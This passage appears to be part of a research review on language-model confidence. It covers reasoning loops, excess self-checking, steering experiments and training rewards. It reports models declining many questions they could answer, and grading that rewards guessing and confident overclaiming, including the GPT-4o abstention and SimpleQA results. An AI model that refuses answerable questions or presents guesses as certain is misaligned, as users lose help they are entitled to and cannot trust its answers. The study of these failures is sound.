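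Restating a known fact in a reasoning trace, like returning to the start, is easy to predict but makes no progress. OpenThinker3-1.5B did this on a problem about arranging letters into pairs, repeating that each word was a sorted pair. QwQ-32B made progress when it took over just before the loop.

The second cause is a small, persistent preference for certain paths. Here all five paths appear equally often in the training examples, but the model learns to favour one or two slightly. It favours the same ones each time it returns to the junction, so at temperature zero it keeps trying paths that have already failed. It reached the goal in 44% of attempts at temperature zero and in about 99% with some randomness.

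Randomness helps less when the model hasn't learned which step makes progress. In a version of the first network where the training examples also included wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. So some excess reasoning can remain even after the obvious loops are gone.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems likely to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to many decimal places, and others are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces looped on 62% of the LoopBench problems but on only 6.7% of the AIME 2025 problems. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning turned on looped on 4.7% of LoopBench. Both models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

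All kinds of model often repeated digits, but mainly reasoning models repeated whole statements. The distilled Qwen model did so on 44.9% of the problems, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, but this contradicts Pipis and colleagues less than it seems to. In the distilled Qwen family, looping fell from 62% to 56% and then 50% as size increased, while the three sizes of Qwen3 all looped on about 30% of problems. One distilled version of Qwen3-8B looped on 15%, about half the rate of the standard version. Size and distillation may matter within some families without predicting which of two unrelated models will loop more.

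### Confidence inside a loop

Before a model starts repeating a statement, its trace often contains many words such as "But" and "Wait", and it goes over the same ideas in different wording. Duan and colleagues think this happens because the model can't find a solution but keeps searching. Low confidence in every available answer could therefore help start a loop, and a lower confidence threshold for accepting an answer might prevent some loops by ending the search before they begin.

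Duan and colleagues found that once the loop begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops towards zero. They attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Most attention goes to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so when the recent tokens are repetitive, they make further repetition more likely.

Pipis and colleagues saw the same rise in confidence after adding endless loops to only one in a thousand of their path-finding training examples. This made almost no difference at the start of a task, but once the model had begun to loop, its probability of repeating the loop climbed towards 1.

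This is confidence about the next word, not an answer. A model could be almost certain that its next word will be "Wait" while any answer it gave would be a guess. To learn whether confidence in the answer also changes, researchers could ask the model for a trial answer on each pass through the loop.

A language model can keep repeating itself without any doubt about its answer, because each repetition makes the same words more probable. Compulsive checking seems to work differently, since the checking may create doubt that leads to more checking.

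### Which kinds of excess a confidence signal could explain

The different reasons for continuing call for different remedies, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart.

| Reason for continuing | Confidence in the current answer | What should shorten the reasoning | Could the same signal cause overclaiming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a good answer | Too low, or below a very high threshold | Higher confidence or a lower threshold | Yes |
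| No rule for giving up | Low, and rightly so | A limit on slow progress | Yes, if the model eventually answers anyway |
| Habit of checking | Often high | Different training, or blocking the words that start a check | No |
| Repetition loop | Not established | More randomness or better learning | Only if low confidence helps to start the loop |

The evidence doesn't show how much excess reasoning belongs in each row, and one trace may belong in several. For example, a model might recheck an answer because its confidence is low, continue out of habit after its confidence has risen, and then get stuck in a loop.

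Nemotron's 1,766 extra tokens could come from habit or from a stopping threshold above 95% confidence. Measuring its confidence more often would not distinguish these explanations, but raising its confidence might, because that should shorten the reasoning only if a threshold determines when it stops. Two findings suggest that at least some of the extra reasoning can be avoided. Hosseini and colleagues shortened traces by training models only to predict their own confidence, and Hu and colleagues describe experiments that reduced overthinking by steering a model's internal activity.

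## Experiments that alter a model's internal confidence

Models tend to check their work more and decline to answer more often when their confidence is low, but hard questions could cause both the low confidence and the behaviour. A model might also report high confidence because it is already about to stop. Researchers can rule out both explanations by changing the model's confidence while keeping the question the same.

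Experiments on people can only approximate a change in confidence alone, because a messier display or a hypnotic suggestion may change other things too. In a language model, researchers can change the internal activity directly.

### How to build a steering direction

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token it processes. To find a direction for confidence, researchers record these lists on trials where the model was confident and trials where it was not. They average each set and subtract the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The difference is the direction. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, with a high-confidence average of (3, 1) and a low-confidence average of (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to a new list of (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the high-confidence average. Subtracting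 it moves the list the other way.

The direction reflects every difference between the two sets of trials, not only the difference in confidence. If the model was right more often on the confident trials, for example, the direction would partly reflect correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared 25 high-confidence trials with 25 low-confidence ones, using only trials that Google's Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly and balancing which option it had chosen. The change they added was between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the model's normal activity.

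### Confidence and the choice to answer

Steering was the third of four phases. In the first, models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and could not decline to answer. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its token probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers corrected them using a separate set of questions and used the corrected values as its confidence.

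The second phase added a fifth option, to decline. Every question had a correct answer, but the instructions warned that some might not and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, a small improvement given how many it declined. It gave 300 right answers, compared with 637 in the first phase, so it probably declined more than 300 questions that it could have got right.

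Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its content or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The exam formula would give this threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were a little over three points. The change from declining to answering was gradual. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o would decline about 27% of questions at 97% confidence and answer about 27% at 57%.

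In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma on 500 of the same questions, none of which they had used to build the direction. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of them.

| | Strongest steering towards low confidence | Strongest steering towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | About 20 | About 50 |
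| Wrong answers per 100 questions | About 14 | About 43 |

Steering Gemma toward higher confidence made it give many answers it had previously withheld. About half of these were right, which is twice the rate expected from random guessing. The weak-signal account predicts this increase in both right and wrong answers, but a change in bias or threshold would have a similar effect.

Steering might work by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing how much confidence it requires before answering. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and changes in the required level accounted for 26%. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because their measure of confidence was almost the same thing as the decision to answer or decline. They measured the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Gemma always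 chose the most probable option, so it declined whenever this gap was negative. Steering that only made Gemma less likely to decline would therefore count as raising its confidence. The steering direction has the same weakness, because the researchers used this gap to sort the trials.

The fourth phase changed the threshold instead. The researchers told models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage sure, and varied it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o declined more as the required percentage rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. But it was more cautious than instructed. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a required level of about 46%. Gemma largely did not follow the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

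A user's instructions can therefore change a model's threshold, which makes the threshold account plausible for abstention. It is unclear whether this also holds for reasoning, because the models had to answer with a single number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* leaves open whether such steering would work when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long reasoning trace.

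### More than one kind of confidence

The four phases also give reason to doubt that confidence is a single number. In all four models analysed, stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

A simple formula fitted to Gemma's internal activity just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. But the same activity poorly predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). On these questions, Gemma does not seem to have had an accurate signal that it failed to use, which counts against the decoupling account.

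Kumaran later steered Gemma 4 31B with two directions, one built from stated confidence and the other from token probability. He built both from activity recorded before the model had the option to decline, which avoids the main problem with the earlier direction. He then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, and steering with either remainder still changed how often the model declined. If the two measures were just noisy readings of one number, the remainders should have had no such effect.

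He also found that activity just after an answer predicted very well whether the model would later stand by it (AUROC 0.94), but only moderately well whether the answer was right (0.66). The directions that best predicted the two were almost perpendicular, so moving along one barely changed the other. Readiness to commit to an answer therefore seems partly separate from evidence that the answer is correct.

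These results rule out the simplest common cause, a single number that determines stated confidence, token probability and the decision to answer. A more complicated common cause is still possible: a model might combine several sources of confidence into a total, and compare that total with a threshold both when deciding whether to answer and when deciding whether to keep reasoning. But if the two decisions weighted the sources differently, a fault in one source could cause a lot of overclaiming and very little excess reasoning.

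### When a familiar name switches off doubt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) gives a more detailed account of one source of overclaiming in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect each other.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a person asks the model a question. When the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features stayed active because the name was unfamiliar, and the model apologised. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and the model replied "Basketball".

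The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

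The model can also give a wrong answer without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

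The model apparently used the familiarity of Karpathy's name as a sign that it could name one of his papers, much as a familiar question can give people a false feeling of knowing the answer. This fits the weak-signal account better than a constant bias, because the same clue is reliable for Jordan's sport but misleading for Karpathy's papers.

The explanation is incomplete, however. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The questions needed only short answers, so the experiments do not show whether a "known answer" feature can also end a long search.

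### Steering the length of reasoning

Other researchers have found directions that control how long a model reasons, but most started from length or style rather than confidence. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a common method. Researchers sort the steps of reasoning traces into those that carry out the solution and those that reflect on it or change approach. The difference in the model's average activity between the two sets gives a direction for more concise reasoning. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used one direction to move models between short, fast reasoning and long, slow reasoning. Longer reasoning was also more accurate in its tests, so a direction that shortens reasoning can also remove useful reasoning.

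A model may partly set the length of its reasoning before it has any answer to be confident in. *Don't Overthink It* describes evidence that a model's activity on the question alone can predict how many tokens of reasoning will follow. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering a model along a direction taken from such activity changed the length of its reasoning but not of its final answer, and that shorter reasoning came with lower accuracy. This effect could come from an early estimate of difficulty or a tendency to write more about certain kinds of problem, but not from confidence in a finished answer.

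Steering can lengthen a model's reasoning without adding real deliberation. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models towards or away from the activity typical of the end of reasoning. Gentle steering changed the length smoothly and had little effect on accuracy. Strong steering away from this activity made models repeat themselves, which made much of the extra length useless. Researchers who lowered a model's confidence and counted only tokens could mistake this kind of breakdown for doubt.

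Doubt and rechecking also seem to have different directions. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues steered two reasoning models and could increase or reduce backtracking separately from expressions of uncertainty. Most of the behaviours they studied had distinct directions. *U-Space* (2026) divides uncertainty into four categories, each with its own direction. Steering a model along the ambiguity direction during reasoning made it less confident.

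Changing the length of a model's reasoning doesn't reliably change its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) added or suppressed phrases that express confidence, which also made some reasoning traces much shorter. Average confidence was nearly the same for short and long traces. Researchers therefore can't treat a direction that shortens reasoning as a confidence direction unless they also measure its effect on confidence.

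### Correct answers that models keep checking

A model's internal activity may contain better information about when to stop reasoning than its behaviour suggests. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small program that predicts from this activity whether an intermediate answer is correct. The probe was accurate and well calibrated, and it could predict correctness before the model had finished stating the answer. When the researchers used its predictions to decide when to stop the reasoning, the models generated 24% fewer tokens and performed about as well.

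Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information, which would be decoupling. However, the probe was trained on examples with known answers, so its success shows only that an outside program can extract the information. If the model has no mechanism that extracts it and uses it to stop, the information does not count as a confidence signal here.

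Some evidence suggests that the information does influence models' behavior. Hu and colleagues describe other probe studies in which information about correctness was closely related to when models reflected on their answers. The contrast with Gemma's weak signal on factual questions may be due to the kind of task. While solving a mathematics problem, a model can find evidence that its answer is right, but it may have no way to check a half-remembered name.

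### Changing confidence during long reasoning

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether confidence controls the length of reasoning. The study used three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. About 87% of the reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models stated an answer about eight times on average before they stopped.

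After each of these statements, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model would give. They built a direction from the difference between high and low ratings. They steered the models along this direction just after an answer and measured how likely the next word was to start another check, such as "Wait" or "But". In other tests, they steered continuously, starting either at an answer in the middle of a trace or at the beginning.

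| Model | Chance that another check begins (low / high confidence) | Further statements of an answer (low / high confidence) | Total length (high confidence) | Accuracy (high confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +36 / −22 points | +6.0 / −6.2 | −15.2% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +42 / −22 points | +4.9 / −2.0 | −8.4% | −0.4 points |
| R1-Distill-32B | +40 / −34 points | +3.3 / −4.4 | −20.0% | −1.2 points |

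In all three models, lowering confidence led to more checking and raising it led to less. When steering began in the middle of a trace, lowering confidence lengthened the remaining reasoning by about 2,500 tokens on average and raising it shortened the reasoning by about 1,300, with little effect on accuracy. In one example, Olmo had reached the correct answer to a competition problem, 107. Without steering, it immediately began checking whether the answer might be smaller. With added confidence, it affirmed 107 and stopped.

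Cheng and colleagues built a second direction for comparison, because one that simply made models end their text would also shorten reasoning. They subtracted the activity after earlier statements of an answer from the activity after the last one. This "commitment" direction controlled checking about as well as the confidence direction, but it barely changed the confidence models stated, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. The confidence direction therefore does more than make models more likely to end their text. It also does not just reflect how late in the reasoning an answer came, because it kept 89% of its effect on checking when the researchers matched the high and low ratings by position.

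These results are good evidence that confidence can influence when a model stops reasoning, but weaker evidence that it usually does. In the next-word test, the added activity was as large as the model's normal activity, far more than in Gemma's case. Without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether a model stopped (a correlation of 0.22 within traces, out of a possible 0.57). This resembles the weak link between confidence and action in some people with OCD. Position along the confidence direction predicted stopping better than stated confidence did in Olmo and Qwen3, but did not predict it at all in R1-Distill.

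Models also sometimes stopped while their confidence was still low, after writing that they had spent long enough on the problem and would go with their current answer. A confidence threshold for stopping that falls with time would explain this. Such cases may combine excess reasoning with overclaiming, if the final answer leaves out the doubt.

Cheng and colleagues found that steering models toward confidence made them word their answers more confidently, but did not test whether it made them overclaim. Steering from the start also slightly reduced average accuracy in all three models, and waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the loss. The researchers suggest that early confidence stops a model from reconsidering important steps. However, the largest drop they highlight, from 80.8% to 75.8% for Olmo on AIME problems, is only six answers out of 120, and R1-Distill did worse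 on the same problems with the delay than without it, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

### Testing both failures with one direction

Steering a model's internal confidence has changed abstention in Gemma and reasoning length in three other models. No study seems to have tested the same steering direction on both behaviors in one model yet, which would be the most direct test of a common cause.

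Researchers could start with a reasoning model that sometimes declines to answer and build a confidence direction from one set of questions. They would then use it to steer the model toward higher and lower confidence on two new sets, one of short factual questions that the model may decline and one of mathematics problems that it usually solves long before it stops reasoning. They would apply the same steering strengths to both sets and record stated confidence, accuracy, abstention and length.

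| Account | Effect of steering towards high confidence | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fewer questions declined and shorter reasoning | Shifting confidence by the right amount makes it accurate and corrects the failure |
| Weak signal | Fewer questions declined and shorter reasoning | Every strength trades one failure for the other |
| Threshold | Fewer questions declined and shorter reasoning | Confidence was accurate before steering, and changing the required level corrects the failure without changing confidence |
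| Decoupling | Higher stated confidence but little change in behaviour | Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model doesn't act on it |
| Separate causes | A change in abstention or in length, but not both | A different direction controls the other behaviour |

In existing experiments, changing confidence changed what models did in both kinds of task, so complete decoupling is unlikely. But overconfidence and endless deliberation could still have separate causes. The direction that made Gemma answer more questions might not affect how long a model reasons, even though researchers describe both it and the direction from the reasoning experiments as confidence.

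A model with low confidence may either keep thinking or decline to answer, and declining sooner would shorten its reasoning. The mathematics problems should therefore first offer no option to decline. Researchers could then add that option and include unanswerable questions, such as those Kirichenko and colleagues collected. If lowering the model's confidence made it reason for longer on these questions without declining more often, it would probably lack a rule for giving up. If raising its confidence made it stop sooner and invent an answer, the same change would have reduced endless deliberation but caused overconfidence.

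The experiment would also need comparison directions. A random direction of the same size would show how much any disturbance affects behaviour, and a commitment direction would show the effect of just making the model stop. Comparing the angle between an abstention direction and a length direction would not be enough, because Cheng and colleagues' confidence and commitment directions were almost perpendicular, yet both controlled how much the models checked.

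## Training that changes confidence or reasoning length

Training changes the model itself, while steering changes its activity only as it writes one answer. Training could also explain both overconfidence and endless deliberation without a faulty confidence signal. If a scoring rule rewards guesses and doesn't penalize length, even a model with an accurate signal could learn to guess and to keep checking.

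### Why grading favours guessing

In the exam that Kalai and colleagues use as a comparison, a right answer earns one point, and guessing always raises the expected score if wrong answers lose nothing. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. One guesses on those 40, getting 10 right and 30 wrong on average, and the other responds "I don't know" to them.

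| Points lost for each wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

If one model guesses when it is unsure and another says "I don't know", their confidence signals could be identical, but only the guesser overclaims, and ordinary grading ranks it higher. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so the grading can encourage guessing even when it isn't used as the training reward.

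*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives a real example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

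The 2026 paper also gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with instructions stating how much credit they would get for declining. They declined more often when the credit was higher. But when declining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four would have scored better by declining every question. At 75%, this means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

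A model that had an accurate confidence signal and followed the stated rule would not have done so badly. Either the models' confidence was too high, or they kept guessing out of habit after the rule changed. The incentive to guess can explain how the habit began, but it doesn't rule out a faulty confidence signal.

Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Endless deliberation has no obvious cause of this kind.

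### When length costs nothing

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right after 2,000 tokens, and another 500 tokens of checking would raise this to 90.5%. If the reward depends only on the answer, the check increases the expected reward, and would do so even if it took 50,000 tokens. A check that can't change the answer has no effect on the reward. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage useless checking, but it does encourage guessing.

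Developers can add a charge for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form:

reward = 1 − *γ* × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

With *γ* at 0.0001, a right answer gets a reward of 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and 0.75 after 2,500. The expected reward for the model in the example is 0.72 if it stops at 2,000 tokens, so the extra check increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of being right above 96%.

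This length penalty does little to end hopeless searches, because a wrong answer earns zero at any length. If the chance of being right is 2%, the same 500 tokens are worthwhile if they raise it to just over 2.1%. Declining to answer also earns zero, so the model still has an incentive to guess. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a penalty that is weaker for long responses, to leave room for reasoning on difficult questions. It could also leave room for reasoning that makes no progress.

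Some evidence suggests that long reasoning traces persist because training doesn't penalize length. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning with a length penalty cut a small model's average response from 9,988 tokens to 5,146, while average accuracy went from 42.3% to 42.6%. But removing a penalty doesn't always lengthen the reasoning. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a length penalty, final answers grew rapidly while reasoning traces stayed about the same length.

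If the scoring rule causes overconfidence and endless deliberation separately, penalizing wrong answers should reduce guessing, and penalizing token use should shorten reasoning. If both depend on a shared confidence signal, training that changes confidence should also change the length of reasoning, even if the training never scores length.

### Training only the confidence

Hosseini and colleagues tested this with ConfSFT, which trains a reasoning model to predict its own confidence partway through a trace.

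1. The model works through competition mathematics problems in the usual way, producing eight traces for each problem.
2. The researchers cut each trace just before some of the places where the model wrote "Wait", and measure its confidence in a trial answer as they did when they tracked Nemotron.
3. They round this score up to a multiple of 2%. A score of 0.71, for example, becomes 72%.
4. They add a phrase introducing the model's confidence to the unfinished trace and train the model to predict the percentage that follows. The training scores no other part of the text.
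5. They repeat the process with new problems and the updated model, for up to eight rounds.

The labels come from the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no answer key. The training doesn't favour short reasoning traces. The trained model doesn't write percentages in its reasoning, and no outside program stops it.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
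| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | −11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | −19.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 70.8% | −11.1% |

These figures are averages over five test sets. The training used only 600 problems, all from the AIME, but the models also wrote less on science and coding problems. The reductions in length were statistically significant, but the changes in accuracy were not. On Nemotron, a method that directly rewards short correct answers reduced length by only 5.5%.

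To find out whether the confidence labels mattered, Hosseini and colleagues repeated the training with other labels.

| What the model learned to predict | Change in Gemma's tokens | Change in Nemotron's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Its own confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Its confidence, with labels shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Its position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

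The savings disappeared when the percentages were shuffled to the wrong points in the traces, so practice at producing percentages can't explain the result. Position labels shortened Gemma's reasoning but not Nemotron's, so tracking progress may account for part of the effect in some models.

The last row is surprising, because labels from the answer key should be the best guide to when an answer is ready. A model may learn less from a two-valued label than from a graded one. Or ConfSFT may train a model to recognise when its answer has settled. In Nemotron's traces, the confidence score was more closely related to whether the trial answer matched the final answer than to whether the trial answer was right. The score may therefore be closer to readiness to commit, which Kumaran found to be partly separate from evidence of correctness.

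ConfSFT is the strongest evidence so far that training a model's confidence can change when it stops reasoning. Unlike steering, it didn't push the models towards higher or lower confidence. Before training, Nemotron reported only a few different percentages. Afterwards, it used a much wider range and predicted the labels more accurately. This fits the weak-signal account, in which a more informative signal should reduce unnecessary reasoning.

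However, this result doesn't show that a single signal controls stopping. Training a model to predict a percentage changes some of the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that it uses to write everything else. The new percentages and the shorter traces could be separate effects of those changes, even though both depend on correctly matched labels.

The shorter traces also kept much the same mix of planning, calculation, checking and other steps. If the training had mainly removed doubts about good answers, checking should have made up a smaller share of the steps. Several methods that directly reward or select short reasoning changed the mix much more.

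The main results are accuracy and length on five test sets, all made up of problems with answers. They don't show whether the models' confidence became better calibrated or whether the models invented fewer answers. If one signal causes both overclaiming and endless deliberation, making that signal more informative should also reduce invented answers.

### When confidence training adds checking

Similar training can also lengthen reasoning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small non-reasoning models. They sampled ten answers to each school mathematics problem and used the share that were right as the confidence label, so a model that got seven of the ten right would learn to state 70% for that problem. As in ConfSFT, they trained the models only on the stated number.

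After training, Llama 3.2 3B's calibration error on new problems from the same set fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and its discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.81. Its average response grew from 227 to 289 tokens. The share of responses in which it checked its work rose from less than 1.5% to 20%, although none of the training examples taught it to check. Responses were longest when its stated confidence was lowest.

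Jang and colleagues also tried training with random labels. The average response was 49 tokens shorter than with correct labels and close to its original length, so most of the extra length depended on accurate labels. But calibration error still fell to about 0.11, roughly half its value before training. Random labels probably just lowered the model's stated confidence in every answer, as a request to look for flaws might.

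The opposite effects on length may reflect how the models behaved before training. Llama rarely checked anything and was overconfident, while Hosseini and colleagues' reasoning models often continued long after reaching high confidence. The weak-signal account predicts both changes, because better information about confidence could make the Llama model continue when its answer is doubtful and make a reasoning model stop when it isn't.

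However, an account that fits both longer and shorter reasoning is hard to disprove with average lengths. A stronger test would check whether training lengthens reasoning on questions where the first answer is wrong and shortens it on questions where the first answer is right. Most of the extra checking in Jang and colleagues' experiment also wasn't endless deliberation. On the harder problems of MATH-500, which the training didn't use, responses grew from 417 tokens to 559 and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%.

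### Committing before reasoning

A model can also settle on an answer too early and then write a long trace that doesn't affect it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, call this premature confidence. They measured confidence by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length, sampling several answers at each cut, and checking how often these matched the final answer, rather than by using a number the model states. They counted the model as prematurely confident if agreement was high from the beginning instead of rising gradually.

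Another model checked the reasoning for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions. Traces with premature confidence had more flaws on all four question sets. The difference was large on commonsense questions (0.47 flaws per trace against 0.17) but small on GPQA's science questions (2.78 against 2.50). The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. For example, one question asked for something a character disliked. The model argued that he would probably favour one of the options, which should have counted against it, but the final answer didn't reflect this argument. From the start of that trace, at least 92% of the sampled answers matched the final one.

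Such a trace may contain both failures, since the model settles on an answer before it has good grounds and then writes reasoning that doesn't change it. But high agreement at the start can also mean that the question is easy. Gai and colleagues found more flaws even among correct answers, so wrong answers alone are less likely to explain the link, though it is still only a correlation.

They also trained a small model with a right-or-wrong reward on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. At some stages of training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the final equation. When told to explain its thinking, one such version solved 59% of the problems, compared with 98% for a version that normally reasoned at length. Its explanations contained 169 flaws in 100 problems, compared with two for the version that reasoned at length. Training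 with a reward that has no length penalty can therefore lead a model to stop writing out its reasoning instead of reasoning at greater length.

Gai and colleagues then added a reward for traces in which confidence grows. At six points in each trace, they measured how often sampled answers were correct, and multiplied the six results by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, respectively. The sum is a penalty, so a negative sum is a bonus. A trace whose sampled answers are right 90% of the time at every point scores zero, while one whose accuracy rises steadily from 0% to 100% earns a bonus of 0.7.

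On a hard version of Countdown, the new reward raised accuracy from 19.1% with the ordinary reward to 61.1% and reduced the share of flawed traces from 93.5% to 45.5%. Some of the accuracy gain came from giving credit to traces that reached the right answer partway through but ended with a wrong one. When Gai and colleagues applied the new reward only to correct responses, accuracy still rose by 24 points.

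This reward favours reaching the right answer later, even if the model could have given it immediately, so it might reduce early commitment by encouraging unnecessary reasoning. It doesn't have to, because the six points are fractions of the trace and a short trace can get the same bonus as a long one. The main results don't include trace lengths, so they don't show whether the training replaced early commitment with unnecessary reasoning.

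### Do calibration rewards change length?

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer with a stated confidence *q*, using this reward:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. Stating 50% confidence scores 0.75 if the answer is right and −0.25 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.25. Stating 90% scores 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of 0.09. In general, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating that chance honestly. A model still gains by guessing, but it now scores lower on average if it presents a guess as certain.

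The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, accuracy was 63.0%, calibration error was 0.37 and discrimination was 0.50. One would expect this calibration error and discrimination if the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. With the calibration reward, accuracy was 62.1%, calibration error was 0.03 and discrimination was 0.69.

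Damani and colleagues also measured the effect on length, with and without a prompt to analyse uncertainty.

| Reward | Prompt to analyse uncertainty | Tokens on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Tokens on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | No | 92 | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | No | 113 | 0.09 | 179 | 0.26 |
| Right or wrong | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 221 | 0.39 |
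| Calibration | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.21 |

With the same prompt, responses were 11% to 36% longer after training with the calibration reward. We would expect this if confidence and reasoning length depend on a shared signal and an overconfident model learned to doubt itself. But the model may only have written more about its uncertainty, without taking longer to reach an answer. The responses were also only a few hundred tokens long, which leaves little room for endless deliberation. A reasoning model that normally writes thousands of tokens would provide a more informative test.

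Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, also used a calibration reward, but they fixed the answer first and trained only the confidence that followed. Stated confidence became better calibrated, so researchers can target overconfident reports without training the answers. The study can't show how this training affects long reasoning. ConfSFT changed reasoning that its training never scored, so the effect seems worth measuring in a reasoning model.

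### Do length penalties increase invention?

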